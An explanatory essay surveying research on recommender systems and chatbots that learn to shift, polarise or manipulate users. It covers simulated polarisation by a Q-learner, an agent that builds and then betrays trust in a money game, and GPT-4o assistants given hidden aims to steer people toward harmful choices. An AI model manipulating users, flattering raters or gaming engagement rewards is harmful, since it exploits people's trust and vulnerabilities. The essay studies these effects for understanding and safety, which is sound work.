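Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on five users, ranging from strong left to strong right, and then ran 10,000 test sessions with each. With left-wing users, the system began with mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter of the session it recommended mainly right-wing articles, even though they drew few clicks. By the second half these users had moved further left, and the system switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the articles could not polarise, got articles they already liked. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user who were not used in training.

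A simple comparison policy, which recommended articles at random ten times and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training still led to tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. However, the simple policy also polarised partisan users somewhat, because its ten random picks included about three opposing articles.

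The main limitation is that the researchers programmed the polarising effect into the simulated users. Their result shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect where it exists, but not that real readers react this way. They also used the basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, a guarantee that the deep neural networks in commercial systems lack.

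### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a system alters its own reward function. A recommender that tampers with users instead changes the person who clicks, while its reward function still counts each click as 1.

According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, three of the remedies require that people's true preferences leave no trace in what the system observes next. A recommender learns from those traces, so it could not work without them. A fourth, more promising remedy would model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user does later. But someone who later became interested in politics on their own would still get hardly any political articles, because the model would be out of date. The designers would have to distinguish changes the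 system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) define "safe shifts" as changes in users' preferences that designers are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One crude baseline is no change at all. Another is the natural shift, which they approximate by how a user's tastes would develop if a recommender chose items at random. They then judge the items a user picks by the user's current tastes, the user's initial tastes and the tastes the natural shift would have produced.

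The simulated users in the test choose more predictably when they have certain tastes, so a recommender earns more reward by shifting users toward those tastes. The table gives total scores per user over a session.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

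The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from users who were choosing things they would once have disliked. A penalty for leaving the safe region largely fixed this problem. It also reduced engagement by 30 percent, a loss the paper describes as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily.

In practice nobody can observe a user's tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. It ranked the recommenders correctly but scored the bad one too highly. For a long-horizon recommender trained in a simulator without the penalty, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could notice the problem but badly underestimate it.

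### Short horizons don't solve the problem

Training a system only on immediate reactions is meant to give it no credit for changing its users. This works in the two-evening example, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how it can fail. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by ending up with an audience that is easier to predict. The incentive to change the audience may exist without affecting what a given algorithm learns. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and revealed if a change in the training method causes it to affect learning.

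Researchers tested this question with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, and most simple short-horizon learners did. The researchers then added an outer training loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each still counted only its immediate reward, but the outer loop kept those whose earlier moves had raised their reward in the next round.

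A/B tests can act as an outer loop of this kind. Suppose the company behind the companion app gives one group of ordinary users only honest replies for 14 evenings and another group only clingy ones. Honest replies average 60 percent approval. Clingy replies get 40 percent on the first evening and 90 percent on each evening after that, for an average of 86 percent. The company releases the clingy version because its average is higher, even though neither version contains a plan to change users.

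Even without an outer loop, an epsilon-greedy Q-learner with a horizon of one step mostly cooperated in three of five runs. It seldom changed its move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and defection usually followed defection. As a result, its value estimates attributed the effects of the previous move to the current one. A chatbot that keeps to one style with each user has the same problem in its data, because a thumbs-up today partly reflects last week's replies.

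Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from its own earlier moves. It worked well in the game but not in a simulated news service, where articles changed both readers' interests and which readers kept coming back, and where the outer loop had sped up these shifts. A remedy that passes a simple test may therefore not be enough for a recommender.

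Some influence also earns reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes trust later, and only a system that optimizes over a longer horizon takes that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change a user gradually for later reward, but it also keeps slow damage from affecting what the system learns. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that training chatbots on the user's next reaction favours agreement and validation even when they work against the user's longer-term interests.

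A system can move people's tastes without any incentive to do so. Standard recommender designs treat preferences as fixed, as Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, point out. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed what happens when a contextual bandit makes that assumption about users whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. In their model,

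new taste = old taste + β × (recommended item − old taste)

where β is the user's sensitivity. Put tastes on a scale from 0 to 1, with a user at 0.4 and an item at 1, and hold β at 0.1, although the paper lets it shrink over time. Ten recommendations of that item move the user to 0.79. In the paper's simulation, the bandit's estimate of the user and the user's actual taste end up at the same point. The log then looks like a record of successful learning, even though the user did part of the moving.

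In this model, algorithms that exploit more can polarise users because they keep recommending the same few items, while exploration varies the recommendations. Exploration can therefore keep a short-horizon learner from accidentally narrowing users' tastes, but it can also help a long-horizon learner discover that changing users earns more reward. A rule that simply reduced exploration would make this discovery less likely but worsen the accidental narrowing.

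There is some evidence of such effects in real people, not just in simulated users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a recommender's cues shifted people's ratings of songs, depending on how much they trusted it. Neither result shows a system planning to change anyone, and shifting a song rating is very different from creating emotional dependence.

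### How far ahead do deployed systems look?

The deliberate, many-step tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is probably not typical of current products, which seem to be trained mostly on immediate feedback. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), written by Pinterest staff, says that most large recommenders still optimise immediate feedback and that web-scale reinforcement learning is scarce. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also about Pinterest, says that many methods put clicks and saves ahead of whether people return. Chatbot training is similar. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained for Meta's assistant reads up to ten turns of conversation but predicts only whether the next reply will get a heart. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says that existing reinforcement learning for language models takes only immediate preferences into account. Williams and colleagues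 tried to train a chatbot over ten steps, but the training was unstable.

Companies have a commercial reason to extend the horizon. In a live test on a video platform, Ben Ayed and colleagues' policy, which optimized over whole sessions, raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 percent. They explored in a simulator because exploration can make the service worse for real users. The simulator uses a model trained on past logs to predict reactions from a user profile and a list of recently shown items. A policy trained in it can learn that one video makes the next more appealing, but it has little chance of discovering how to change someone over several months.

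The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has gone further by deploying a system that is rewarded for the whole future relationship between a viewer and a video author, from the first click to following the author and sending gifts (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*). Its stated aim is to "progressively strengthen the mutual stickiness" between them. Only about 0.01 percent of the training examples include a gift, so the system also uses clicks and views, which are more frequent, to help it learn what leads to gifts. In live tests, user satisfaction and profits rose.

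This is the deployed system most similar to the two-evening example, because the reward depends on a bond that takes time to build. The results aren't evidence of tampering, because they don't separate viewers who simply found an author they like from those who were lonely and came to spend more than they could afford.

A system can also optimize for long-term engagement without planning multiple steps ahead. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest method that learns from users' histories which immediate actions tend to precede long-term engagement, then rewards those actions. The reward already accounts for the longer horizon, so the recommender doesn't have to. Whether a product uses reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it optimizes.

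### Which changes are acceptable?

Forbidding all influence would rule out much of what people want from these systems. The two-evening table could equally describe a hard language exercise, which few learners enjoy at first and most enjoy later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence as any difference between how a person's judgements develop and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will always convert him.

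Using only Bob's initial preferences protects him if training starts before he has changed. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule keeps him one, and pulls him back if he later has doubts. Periodic retraining may not help, since he will just restate his current view. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
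|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Gives the system free rein to shape the final judge |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out improving on that course |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on how they change | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
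| The person now, for the next reaction only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

According to the paper, recommenders that use reinforcement learning most closely resemble the first rule. Standard chatbot training, in which people judge a reply after reading it, resembles the second. That rule gives a model an incentive to win the rater over by flattery or by hiding information.

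Any rule that relies on how people would have changed without the system needs a good estimate of that change. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data on how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks. In its separate test with simulated histories, all 25 leading models chose users' abandoned preferences more often than random errors would explain. A system that cannot tell that someone has changed will have trouble judging whether it caused the change.

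The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. It then picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy improves on for every version. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might pass if the person would welcome its influence before and after, but Bob's recommender can pass only by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system.

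## Can learning algorithms find weaknesses in real people?

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated readers, and their recommender then found it. Researchers can't specify real people's reactions in advance, so a harder test is whether an algorithm can learn how people behave and use what it learned to influence new people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran that test with three simple online games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In all three, a trained agent moved people's behaviour towards a goal the researchers had set.

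### Training against a model of the player

The researchers began with records of people playing each game in its ordinary form. For the first game they used data from an earlier study, and for the other two they collected their own. They then trained a recurrent neural network on the records. This type of network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, which it used here to predict the player's next choice.

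They then froze this player model and trained a reinforcement learning agent against it. The agent controlled what the game showed or paid out, and it earned reward when the player model did what the researchers wanted. The trained agent then ran the game for new people. In two of the games, it picked each move using the player model's running summary of the person's choices.

In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares. After each choice, the player saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The agent decided before each choice which squares would pay, and it earned reward whenever the player picked a target square, such as the left one. It could not pay for the target every time, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The player model came from the choices of 484 people. When the agent was then tested on 157 new people,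 they chose the target 70 percent of the time.

The agent achieved this through timing. A reward on a square affects only a player who picks that square in that round. In simulated games, the agent typically opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the model predicted that the player would stay with the target, the agent started placing rewards on the other square. If a player picks the target nine times in ten, they will find about one of every ten rewards placed on the other square, but all ten count towards the quota of 25.

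Once the habit had formed, the agent also rewarded target choices only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, it rewarded them more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back to the target. The agent put a reward on the other square in the next round, when these players were unlikely to find it.

These tactics were specific to human players. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against a Q-learning program, which chose the target 73.4 percent of the time. When they swapped the two agents, the one trained on human data got the Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2 percent of the time, and the one trained against the Q-learner got the model of human players to choose it 58.1 percent of the time. A textbook theory of learning would therefore have been a poor guide to which tactics work on people.

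The steering did not necessarily cost players money, because a player who chose the same square every time would have earned exactly 25 cents, whichever square it was. The result shows that players' choices can be controlled, but not that players are vulnerable in the sense of reacting favourably to harm.

### Mistakes and misplaced trust

In the second game, people watched a series of 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common kind and not press it for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the shapes. The agent could change only the order of the shapes. It trained on a model of 770 people and received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who faced its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The researchers counted only players with fewer than 32 errors, so careless players don't explain the difference.

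People in the original data made more mistakes on rare shapes late in the game, and the agent moved more of those shapes toward the end. It still spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have put players on alert. This is a small effect in a dull task, but the agent exploited a lapse that most people share and needed no cue about the individual player.

In the third game, people could lose real money. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any part of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent. The agent played the partner and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Its model of the players was based on 232 people whose partner had returned random shares. These people tended to send more after a generous repayment.

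One version of the agent was rewarded for keeping as much as possible over the ten rounds. In a test with 209 people, it made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a cautious player sends 4 units early on, they triple to 12, and the agent keeps only 3 after repaying 75 percent. If the high repayments persuade the player to send all 20 units in the last round, the agent keeps 60.

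The agent kept significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Its early moves gave up reward for later reward, like the clingy reply in the two-evening example, but here the people were real. The researchers had specified the goal but not the sequence of generosity and betrayal. The players made an ordinary mistake, since it is usually sensible to trust someone who has treated you well.

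A second version used the same method to make the outcome fair. It was rewarded only at the end, and the reward was larger when the gap between the two players' earnings was smaller. When a player sent 10 units, which became 30, this agent returned about 30 percent of them, leaving each side with about 20. It also repaid generously in early rounds to encourage larger investments, because a player who sends very little ends up ahead whatever the partner does. With 155 people, it produced a smaller gap than either the random partner or the selfish agent. Both versions used the same knowledge of how people come to trust, so the harm in the first version came from its reward.

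### The trial and error took place on a model

The agent in these games explored by practising against the player model instead of people, using epsilon-greedy for the choice and trust games. Dezfouli and colleagues explain that training directly on people would have been too slow and needed too many trials. They trained the choice-game agent for up to 900,000 steps in each of 18 configurations. If every step were a round with a live person, a run of that length would require 9,000 people playing 100 rounds each.

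That obstacle is much smaller for a large platform. The invented companion app has a million interactions a day, so it would produce as many rounds in less than a day. A company could also copy the laboratory method by training against a model fitted to its existing logs, as Ben Ayed and colleagues did at Pinterest for a benign purpose. A strict limit on random trials with live users would not prevent this kind of training.

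A model fitted to people's ordinary behaviour may predict badly once an agent leads them into unusual situations. The agent in the choice game scored 76.4 percent against the model but 70 percent against people, though the researchers suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may explain some of the gap. They propose collecting data on how people respond to the agent, retraining the model on it and repeating the process, which they expect would often converge on the desired behaviour. A product that periodically retrains on user reactions already runs this kind of loop.

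### A robot that learned from passers-by

*What you reward is what you learn* describes one of the clearest published examples of direct exploration on people. A humanoid robot 28 centimetres tall gave directions and chatted with visitors in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. Thompson sampling chose among six speaking styles, which combined three speeds with two levels of detail. Over more than 1,400 encounters, the researchers tried three definitions of success in turn: a rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a farewell, and a conversation with at least two turns on each side. Visitors supplied the ratings, while three researchers watched a video feed and voted on whether conversations met the other two definitions.

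When ratings were the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed and in detail half the time. With the other two rewards, it favored other ways of speaking.

| Speaking style | Reward: proper ending | Reward: two or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 20.0% | 42.4% |
| Slow, detailed | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Normal, concise | 30.8% | 21.2% |
| Normal, detailed | 21.9% | 3.9% |
| Fast, concise | 23.8% | 5.8% |
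| Fast, detailed | 1.7% | 25.1% |

Results differed most for fast, detailed speech. When success meant a proper ending, this style failed in all eight attempts, and the robot almost stopped using it. When success meant further turns, it succeeded 59.8 percent of the time and became the second most frequent choice. Rewarding a system for keeping people talking can therefore favour a style that would be eliminated if the reward were for letting them finish. This matters for companion apps that try to keep users from saying goodbye.

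The percentages are less exact than they look. Under the third reward, the robot tried slow, concise speech 198 times and fast, detailed speech 117 times, although their success rates differed by less than a percentage point. It probably favoured the slow, concise style because of early luck. The researchers also ran the conditions on different floors and at different times, so the crowds may have differed.

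A later analysis of the recordings found that when the robot used slow, concise speech, people who came alone had about a fifth of the odds of giving a high rating that people in groups had. With normal, detailed speech, the gap disappeared. The robot's bandit ignored such context, but a contextual bandit could have learned to treat people who came alone differently. The statistical evidence is weak, and talking in more detail to someone who is alone is hardly harmful. Still, a system could reach lonely people through a simple, visible feature like being alone.

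### Rewarding people for opening up

A reward can also depend directly on how much emotion a person shows. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, built a survey chatbot that asks about life at a university, including discrimination and exclusion. After every answer it picks one of five kinds of follow-up, such as asking for an example or thanking the person for sharing. It scores answers from 0 to 1 with the formula

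score = 0.20 × length + 0.20 × self-disclosure + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × specificity

and its reward is the rise in score from one answer to the next. Each ingredient also runs from 0 to 1. Self-disclosure is a count of words such as "I" and "my", up to three. Emotion is the strength of feeling that a sentiment program detects, whether positive or negative.

A neutral ten-word answer with no "I" scores about 0.07. If the next answer is 29 words long, uses "I" three times and has a sentiment of −0.8, it scores 0.68 even without any specific detail. A sentiment of +0.8 would score the same. The learner therefore gets the same reward for making a student enthusiastic as for making one upset, and more for either than for leaving the student calm.

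Tang and Shang tested the chatbot's exploration only on students simulated by a language model, though its initial estimates came from 96 real conversations with an earlier chatbot. With 30 percent random exploration, scores rose by 0.076 more than with the earlier chatbot's fixed mix of questions (p = 0.044). This result is fragile because they compared three settings without correcting for multiple comparisons. The chatbot came to use validating remarks ten times as often as the earlier one did. Tang and Shang suggest using the approach for mental-health screening, but it is unknown whether such remarks would get distressed students to open up. One safeguard is that the system discards what it has learned about each person when the conversation ends.

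### Bandits that choose the wording of notifications

Notification systems explore on very large numbers of real people. The language-learning company Duolingo uses a bandit algorithm to pick each learner's daily reminder from a pool of prewritten messages, and counts a completed lesson as success. Its engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. They compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner, because some messages go to people who would have practised anyway. The best wording varied with the language studied, and messages became somewhat less effective once learners had seen them, so the algorithm is less likely to pick recent ones. Within weeks of the live test, more learners were completing lessons more often.

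The company jokes that people who swipe its reminders away have "probably felt a bit guilty". If guilt does bring them back, the bandit can learn to send reminders that cause guilt without measuring guilt. But completing lessons is also what users signed up for, so a completed lesson is a far better reward than a click.

Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) show in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* how far clicks can diverge from a message's intended result. They work for Aampe, which sells such personalisation systems. In an 11-month trial with about 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app, a Thompson sampling algorithm assembled messages from parts such as greetings, offers and tones of voice, and chose when and through which channel to send them. A randomly chosen tenth of users got the app's standard messages instead.

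During the first four months, while marketers kept supplying new parts, users opened the app from a notification on 65.3 percent more days than with standard messages. Days with a purchase or similar result rose by 0.3 percent. Over the next seven months, without the marketers, the increases were 57 percent and 0.2 percent, the second too small to distinguish from zero. The system had learned to get people to tap but hardly affected whether they ordered. Some of the extra taps may reflect how often it sent messages, which it also controlled, rather than their wording. The trial did not measure whether users were glad to get the messages.

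A learning algorithm can find a weakness only if one of its actions triggers it. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a marketplace's tests of push messages. Data from a randomised test of about five wordings showed that a quick proxy reward would have steered a bandit against the company's main goal. The company then chose a better reward and ran a new bandit that had five messages and picked among them at random 10 percent of the time. The new bandit had no overall effect on business results, because the messages performed almost identically for the users who produced most of the conversions.

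When people write the messages a bandit chooses from, it can favour a guilt-inducing one only if someone has written it. Jeunen and colleagues expect language models to take over the writing, which would remove that check. Other designs give the learner more information about its users. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a contextual Thompson sampler that chooses among four types of exercise message using measures such as self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do something. The sampler is meant to help people exercise more, but a learner rewarded for clicks could use the same trait to find people who are easy to discourage.

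### How people respond to manipulative advice

The notification trials don't show what would happen if a system found a harmful emotional tactic. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on the language model GPT-4o. One gave neutral help, another had a hidden aim of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Each participant considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

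In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option, such as blaming themselves, in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative assistant, 41.5 percent with the manipulative assistant that also had the tactics, and 12.8 percent with the neutral assistant. For purchases, the rate was about 60 percent with both manipulative assistants. The paper's results section gives the neutral rate for purchases as 28.3 percent, but its abstract gives 35.8 percent.

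These assistants were told they would earn 100 points for the hidden target and 50 for any other harmful option, but they did not learn, because the points were not used to train them. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible people are to such advice and doesn't test whether an algorithm would discover it.

In the study's emotional scenarios, 86.4 percent of participants found the manipulative assistant helpful, almost the same as the 87.1 percent for the neutral one. A system trained on those judgements would have received almost no signal against the manipulation. Only 75.6 percent found the version with the list of tactics helpful, so training on approval might have discouraged its cruder methods but not the manipulation by the version without the list.

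### Distress, attachment and time

Sabour and colleagues had good ethical reasons to exclude people with reported mental or physical health conditions and to use invented dilemmas. But these choices removed many of the people most likely to be vulnerable and the distress that might make them so. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem made harmful switches more often in the purchase scenarios, which hints that the effect could be larger among the people excluded. However, people may examine advice more carefully when their own friendships or savings are at stake.

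Participants had little chance to form attachments in any of these experiments. Even the trust game, which came closest, lasted only ten rounds and was played with a stranger. A companion app's user may have months of shared history with a character and may fear losing it, so the app can make threats and promises that a game partner cannot.

Longer exposure could strengthen or weaken a tactic's effect. Participants in the emotional scenarios became somewhat more prone to harmful switches over the three dilemmas, though the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Duolingo's reminders became less effective with repetition, and the extra appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots shrank during Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment. When a tactic weakens, a learner that keeps exploring could find a new one, as Duolingo's bandit does when it rotates its messages.

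## What does the evidence from recommender systems show?

A video recommender chooses from billions of items, some of which could hurt the person who sees them, whereas Duolingo's bandit could choose only among reminders that people had written for it. To prove that a recommender found a vulnerability by exploring and then used it, an investigator would have to show four things: that the system explores, that it infers that someone is in a vulnerable state, that it serves that person more harmful material as a result, and that the material harms them. The system counts as inferring the state if it responds to a cue for it, as the invented companion app did with late-night messages.

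Researchers have mostly studied the links separately, on different platforms and in different people, and the evidence is uneven.

| Link | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The system explores | Strong for one Google video platform; suggestive for TikTok |
| It infers a vulnerable state | Weak: feeds respond to behaviour that may accompany such a state |
| It serves more harmful material as a result | Moderate that some unhappy teenagers see more of it; weak on the reason |
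| The material harms the person | Moderate for some kinds of video in experiments; weak for whole feeds |

### How much of a TikTok feed is exploration?

Outsiders can't see why TikTok picked a given video, so they have to infer it from what people watched. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used viewing histories donated by 347 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law. It analyzed the first 1,000 recommendations to each of the 220 people who had at least that many.

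The researchers counted a video as personalised if it had any of seven links to the person's past activity. For example, it might come from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with one of those 50 that the person had liked or watched to the end. They counted all other videos as exploration.

Unrelated videos sometimes share a hashtag by chance. To measure this noise, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between users, and about 20 percent of the videos in the shuffled feeds still counted as personalised. Five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed regardless of content averaged 31 percent. The figure for real users was a little over half. After allowing for the noise, the researchers concluded that TikTok exploited people's interests in 30 to 50 percent of the videos.

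The lower figure comes from subtracting 20 from 50, which is slightly too harsh, because only unpersonalised videos can match by chance. If a share p of the feed is personalised and a fifth of the rest matches by accident, then

p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5

and p is 37.5 percent.

More than half of the feed would then be exploration, but this probably overstates how much TikTok experiments. The method counts a video as exploration if it finds no visible link, such as a matching hashtag or creator. TikTok may have chosen such a video because it was popular everywhere or because people with similar histories had enjoyed it. The video would count as exploration even if the system had predicted with high confidence that the viewer would like it.

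The degree of personalisation also varied widely between users. In the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds, 74 percent of videos counted as personalised, compared with 31 percent in the least personalised quarter. The first group liked 14 percent of the videos they saw, and the second liked 3 percent. Vombatkere and colleagues name likes and follows as the main drivers of personalisation, but the argument is partly circular because liking a video is one of the things that makes later videos count as personalised.

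### A second audit with different results

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat Vombatkere and colleagues' study and an earlier one by Boeker and Urman that had used automated accounts. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code didn't work, and the published code for Boeker and Urman's study was incomplete. Rebuilding the audits took about nine person-months.

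In January and February 2025, the team ran pairs of automated accounts through four sessions of 250 videos each. One account in each pair treated all videos alike. In the main tests, the other account liked videos about subjects such as food, pets and games, or watched them for longer.

Watching now appeared to be the strongest signal, whereas the earlier studies had ranked following first. There was a marked effect when an account watched a video four times, but watching it twice added little. If this is right, a person can change their feed unintentionally, just by continuing to watch something upsetting.

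Videos with the target hashtags made up about 36 percent of the feeds. This figure measures something different from the earlier estimate of 30 to 50 percent, though Mosnar and colleagues consider the two similar. The earlier estimate was the share of videos linked to a person's own past. The 36 percent includes any video tagged with one of 34 popular terms, including "fun", "love" and "cute", so many videos would match by chance.

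For accounts that liked videos, the share of videos on their target subjects fell until they had seen about 1,000 videos, then rose sharply. This resembles exploration, as if the system had searched widely before narrowing its recommendations. However, most of the likes and follows were missing from the account data the researchers requested from TikTok. The recommender may never have received them, in which case the pattern has some other cause. TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

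The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Feeds in different countries had little in common by a strict measure of shared hashtags, but were about 65 percent similar by a looser one. An outside audit can therefore show that much of a TikTok feed has no obvious link to the user's history, but it can't yet reliably measure how much of the feed is exploration, and any estimate may soon be out of date.

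### Google's case for exploring

The best evidence that a large recommender explores comes from Su and colleagues, who ran their experiments at Google. An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the benefit of exploration, because if exploration helps a new video become popular with one group of users, the video also becomes available to the comparison group. So they divided the videos as well as the users, and showed each group only its own share of the videos.

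In one group, the system reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it had to compete without a reserved slot. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos in this group passed thresholds ranging from 10,000 to 10 million further positive reactions.

The team hid a random part of the videos from some users for four weeks to test whether viewers benefit from a larger pool of videos. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. In a separate six-week test, the system ranked videos by a form of Thompson sampling. Users reacted positively to 1.25 percent more topics, and the number of satisfied users rose.

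These results make it hard to argue for banning exploration. They are also based on the company's predictions of satisfaction from survey answers, which are a better measure than clicks. But the results are averages, so a small group could still have ended up worse off.

The exploration in these experiments also mainly gathered information about videos rather than users. The system's uncertainty was higher for new and unpopular videos, but about the same for active and inactive users. Each trial still provides some information about the viewer, but testing whether a new cooking video is any good is very different from testing how a lonely person reacts to sad content.

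Too much novelty in recommendations may put people off. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) applied four standard recommenders to old records of film ratings and music listening, and measured how often the recommended list included the item a person chose next. As the lists became more varied, this rate often levelled off or fell, and did so sooner for people with short histories.

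Nobody saw those lists, so the study can't show that anyone grew tired of novelty. A more varied list may just be worse at predicting the next choice. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that one level of exploration suits everyone, particularly new users, whom a system has the most to learn about.

### Accounts that linger on sad or dangerous content

Journalists and campaigners have used test accounts to see whether a feed becomes darker when someone shows an interest in dark material. The *Wall Street Journal* created more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. According to Vombatkere and colleagues' summary of the investigation, watch time alone strongly affected the recommendations, and accounts that lingered on videos about depression often received more and more problematic content.

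The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that an investigation with the organisation Reset found that Instagram recommended accounts full of images of severely underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. Many of these accounts openly promoted anorexia or bulimia, with target weights as low as 77 pounds. Instagram says that it removes posts encouraging these disorders.

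These tests show that a platform served more of what an account had already paid attention to. They can't show that it detected anyone's emotional state, because the programs that lingered on depression videos weren't depressed. Mosnar and colleagues' accounts were also served more videos of pets and food after lingering on those.

That is still a reason for concern, because a depressed teenager who lingers on the same videos sends the platform the same signal as the program. But the investigators chose in advance what their accounts would linger on, and they did not measure how often distressed people behave that way. Researchers need to look at real people's feeds to find that out.

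### Meta's study of teenagers unhappy with their bodies

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), which the Deccan Chronicle printed in full under the same title, made public an internal Meta study. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

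They looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as prominent display of chests, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and posts about disordered eating. This made up 10.5 percent of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the other teenagers. A broader group of posts, which Meta classed under headings such as "Risky behavior" and "Suffering", made up 27 percent of what the 223 saw, compared with 13.6 percent for the others.

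The 223 teenagers who reported frequent unhappiness were 19 percent of the sample. If all the teenagers used Instagram equally, these 223 received about 43 percent of the material related to eating disorders, so most of it still went to the others.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect, and that unhappy teenagers might be looking for such posts. They also formed the groups by asking about feeling bad *after using Instagram*, so upsetting posts there may have caused a teenager's unhappiness without any system having responded to an existing vulnerability.

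Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. In her view, it supports the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches. This makes it less likely that the teenagers had searched for the material, but Instagram may still have shown it to them because of what they watched, liked and followed.

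Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that might be unsuitable for teenagers. The company had designed the tools to catch violations of its rules, and most of this content didn't break them. A filter has to recognise such posts as a category, but a recommender can spread them just by learning that people who watch one tend to watch another.

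### Evidence from TikTok feeds

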